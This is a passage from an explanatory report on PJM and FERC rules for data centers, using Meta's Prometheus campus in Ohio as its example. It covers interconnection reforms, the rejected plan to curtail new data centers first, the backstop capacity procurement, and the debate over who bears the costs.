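| PJM's faster process for connecting large users and plants | Pending at FERC |
| PJM's plan to cut off some new data centers first | Rejected 9 October 2026 |
| PJM's registry of large users | Approved 9 October 2026 |
| PJM's special procurement of new capacity | Amended plan pending at FERC |

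**Users beside power plants.** A data center can connect to a power plant on the plant's side of its grid connection. The plant then has less power to send to everyone else, but the data center may still need the grid when the plant breaks down. Constellation complained to FERC that PJM had no clear rules for this arrangement. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued on 18 December 2025, partly agreed and told PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service:

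- Interim service lets a data center connect before the necessary grid upgrades are finished. PJM can cut it off before the grid reaches an emergency, so the customer pays no capacity charge, as K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains.
- Firm contract demand lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power and rely on the neighboring plant for the rest.
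- Non-firm contract demand provides grid power only when there is enough to spare.

According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant also can't withdraw capacity from the grid to serve a data center until the upgrades that replace that capacity are in service. This protects other customers from suddenly losing a reactor they depend on.

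FERC also closed a loophole for behind-the-meter plants. Under the old rules, a 250 MW data center with its own 200 MW plant could pay for transmission as if it were a 50 MW customer, even if it needed the full 250 MW from the grid whenever the plant failed. In June 2026, FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold for subtracting on-site generation in this way, not counting backup generators, according to the National Law Review. It also required that customers with larger plants be offered an alternative to full service, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026) describes. These customers can pay less, but only if they limit the power they take from the grid.

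**Connecting large users.** In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. FERC instead issued separate orders on 18 June 2026 requiring six grid operators to justify their rules or propose better ones. White & Case notes that the orders apply to users above 50 MW that connect to lines above 69 kV. They cover the connection process and who pays for upgrades and transmission.

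Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that this was less than the Trump administration had wanted. Lawyers at the firm Willkie were more positive, writing in *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) that similar cases had produced workable rules for each company with less litigation. But a data center company may face different terms in each region.

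PJM filed its answer in November. It proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Studying them together makes sense because a plant near a data center can reduce the need for new lines. For Prometheus, the change would matter mainly if Meta connected more buildings to the grid.

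### The plan to cut off new data centers first

PJM's most direct response to the shortage was to propose a service for data centers that come online before the power plants needed to supply them. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), filed on 13 August, would let a new user of at least 50 MW connect without bringing its own new supply. In return, the user would have to cut its demand before other customers when supplies ran low. Utility Dive reported that the rule would cover data centers that come online after 1 June 2027.

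The cuts would have started at the first of PJM's three emergency alert levels, while forced blackouts for ordinary customers come at the third. Utilities would have carried out the cuts, and a data center with backup generators could have used them to keep running. PJM also suggested that data centers might receive credit for cutting their use.

From 2029/30, the plan would also have left these users' demand out of the amount of capacity PJM bought at auction. A data center that had agreed to go without grid power in an emergency would then no longer have raised everyone's capacity costs. This was probably the most valuable part of the plan for households, because it would have reduced the amount PJM bought by more than a small correction to the forecast could.

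FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that cutting off these customers intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC let PJM keep only its definition of a large load and the registry, which will record each user's size, location and backup generation.

New Albany shows why discrimination was a serious objection. Epoch AI expects Vantage's three buildings at Prometheus to start in July 2027, a month after the proposed cutoff. If they used the grid, PJM's plan could have cut their roughly 230 MW first, while Meta's older buildings kept normal service. Both groups would strain the grid equally during a heat wave. PJM could reply that earlier customers connected when the region still had enough power plants, but any cutoff has to be set at some date, and this one would have favored companies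 that built early.

*FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) reports that FERC's decision left curtailment largely to the states. According to *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026), the region's newly elected leaders, who campaigned on energy costs and limits on data centers, will now help write the rules. They include Amy Acton, who becomes Ohio's governor in January.

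### Buying new plants for the shortage

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's states urged PJM to hold a special procurement of new power plants and charge the data centers that needed them. PJM calls the result the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years, whereas the regular auction sets a price for only one year.

PJM would pay at most $555 per MW per day on average, almost exactly the price it calculated the July auction would have reached without the cap. At that price, a standard gas plant credited with 76% of its full output would earn about $2.3 million per megawatt over 15 years, nearly two thirds of what the first Socrates plants cost per megawatt to build.

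On 29 September, FERC accepted the original plan but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. FERC wanted to examine how PJM would divide the cost, what collateral electricity sellers must post, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. FERC also invited PJM to file a better version.

PJM filed the amended proposal on 29 October. Under the plan described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding opens on 1 March 2027 and PJM announces the results on 10 May. Each area's share of the cost would depend on how much its large users' demand is expected to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. Central Ohio is growing quickly, so AEP's area would probably pay a large share.

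PJM bills the companies that sell electricity for the procurement, rather than billing data centers directly. Power Magazine reports that states would decide how to divide the cost among retail customers, so Ohio regulators would decide whether households contribute. If PJM bought 6,800 MW at the maximum price, the cost would be about $1.4 billion a year. This would add less than $2 a month to the example household's bill if the cost were spread across the region in proportion to peak demand, though AEP customers could pay more if Ohio didn't assign the cost to data centers.

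The purchase may be much smaller. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies said it could fall to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users. The maximum cost would then be about $130 million a year. The lower forecasts support critics who said the earlier ones were too high, though even a shortage of 630 MW would have left the July price at its cap.

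Time is also short, because the results would come less than 13 months before June 2028 and Socrates South took 14 months to build. Batteries are quicker to build, and Energy-Storage.news reported that they could have an advantage in the bidding. A new reactor or large gas plant couldn't be ready by that summer unless construction had already started.

### What would count as Meta's own supply

Meta could point to three sources of power it has arranged, but none clearly meets PJM's test for bringing new supply by 2028.

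PJM would reduce the size of the procurement to reflect private contracts, but only those for new resources, according to the American Public Power Association. Contracts for existing output from Perry and Davis-Besse would not count toward that reduction.

The uprates are new supply that should help meet PJM's needs in the 2030s. They would almost certainly come too late to reduce a procurement for 2028/29, because Vistra expects to finish the first in late 2031. Vistra might connect them sooner if they qualify for a faster review track. FERC (2026) describes a PJM proposal for such a track, which would consider up to ten large new or expanded plants a year. Perry's 213 MW uprate is the most likely candidate.

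The gas plants supply new power, but PJM can't count them as capacity because they aren't connected to its grid. They also don't fall under the December 2025 order, which covers users connected to a plant that is connected to PJM (Blank Rome, 2026).

This would change if Meta connected the gas-powered buildings to the grid. Socrates South's 200 MW is well above the 50 MW threshold, so Meta couldn't subtract the plant's output and pay only for the remainder. It could reserve a small amount of firm grid power and rely on the gas plant for the rest, or pay for enough service to run the buildings when the plant was down. The second option would cost more but would let Meta remove some of the spare turbines.

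The procurement would add little to Meta's costs for buildings already running at full power in summer 2026, because PJM would measure growth from that point. Grid-connected buildings added later would increase AEP's share. If the Vantage buildings connected to the grid and had to cover all their capacity at the maximum price, the bill would be about $44 million a year.

Promises to protect consumers leave all of these questions open. PJM's curtailment proposal cites the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which refers to protecting Americans "from higher prices" and supporting the grid. Those words could cover anything from paying for a substation to financing enough new plants to keep the capacity price unchanged. Meta's January statement is similarly vague because it doesn't define "full costs". Regulators can enforce a tariff or a contract much more easily than a general promise.

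### Could Prometheus have to reduce its use?

No rule currently requires Prometheus to be cut before other customers in routine cuts. PJM's proposal would have spared the older buildings, but FERC rejected it. Meta could still agree to reduce its demand in exchange for payment, as many large companies in Ohio do.

In a severe emergency, the grid-connected buildings are as exposed to power cuts as other customers. If PJM can't balance supply and demand by other means, it orders utilities to disconnect load, and AEP Ohio decides which circuits to switch off. The federal government can give PJM temporary extra powers, as it did in May 2026 when it allowed cuts to data centers.

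Later orders have focused on data centers' backup generators. DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), issued on 1 September, allowed PJM and local utilities to order data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort. DOE issued a similar order in July. If Meta's older buildings have enough generators, Meta could keep training there while drawing less from the grid, but this would increase local pollution.

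Meta could also reduce power without stopping its computers. Lowering the GPUs' power limit by a sixth would save roughly 35 MW across the older buildings, and Meta's Dimmer software can already adjust the limits. The training job would slow by probably a little more than 5%. For a few hours a year, that would be far less disruptive than an abrupt shutdown.

Cutting off the gas-powered buildings wouldn't help PJM, because they have no grid connection. It could free up some gas on a very cold day, but the grid emergency orders don't directly address that.

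Large computer loads may also face technical rules. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, asked FERC in October for permission to register the owners and operators of such loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Registration would make it easier to require data centers to stay connected during a brief voltage drop or to limit sudden changes in their demand. The proposal is pending, and it would not by itself determine whose power is cut during a shortage.

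### The arguments over who should pay

The market monitor wanted PJM to refuse large users until the region had enough capacity and transmission to serve them reliably. It filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM had this authority. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026. According to RTO Insider, FERC reasoned that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to fix it. The monitor's approach would protect existing customers better than any other proposal, but it could delay useful projects for years and push more companies to build isolated plants.

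FERC stressed that it had rejected the complaint for procedural reasons. According to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), the commission acknowledged that the monitor had raised "very important issues" about large loads. FERC has not ruled that connecting data centers faster than new power plants is safe or fair.

Consumer advocates want data centers to pay for the shortage, and several want PJM to delay its next auction until it removes data centers' demand from the auction's target. The advocates have a strong case on price, since households didn't cause the sudden growth and can't sign 20-year contracts to avoid higher prices. But delaying the auction gives power plant developers less notice of what they will earn, which could make a shortage worse.

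Power plant owners prefer higher prices to further intervention, which they say discourages investment. They may be right over a decade, but until developers can build new plants faster, higher prices would mostly raise owners' income from existing plants.

Utilities worry that a company that sells electricity could owe payments for a new plant for 15 years after a data center cancels its project. PJM's amended proposal is meant to reduce this risk through new payment and collateral terms. Lower collateral helps smaller sellers take part, but if one of them defaults, other PJM members may have to cover the loss. In Indiana, NiSource has created a separate company to supply large customers so that its other customers don't bear the risk. AEP Ohio can't easily do the same because it no longer owns a fleet of power plants.

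States gained influence when FERC rejected the curtailment plan. They can decide which customers pay and set conditions for new data centers, and they answer to local voters. But the 13 states share one grid. If Ohio allows rapid growth without requiring data centers to cut demand in an emergency, households in Pennsylvania also face higher prices and a greater risk of blackouts. A company can also build in whichever state has the easiest rules.

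Technology companies say they cover the costs they create and shouldn't face special rules because of their industry. Meta has a stronger case than a company that relies entirely on the grid, since it is paying for isolated gas plants and future uprates. The strongest counterargument is that a new factory or housing development rarely adds hundreds of megawatts within two years. Rules based on the size and speed of growth would address Meta's objection to singling out data centers and still apply to most of the load Meta plans to connect.
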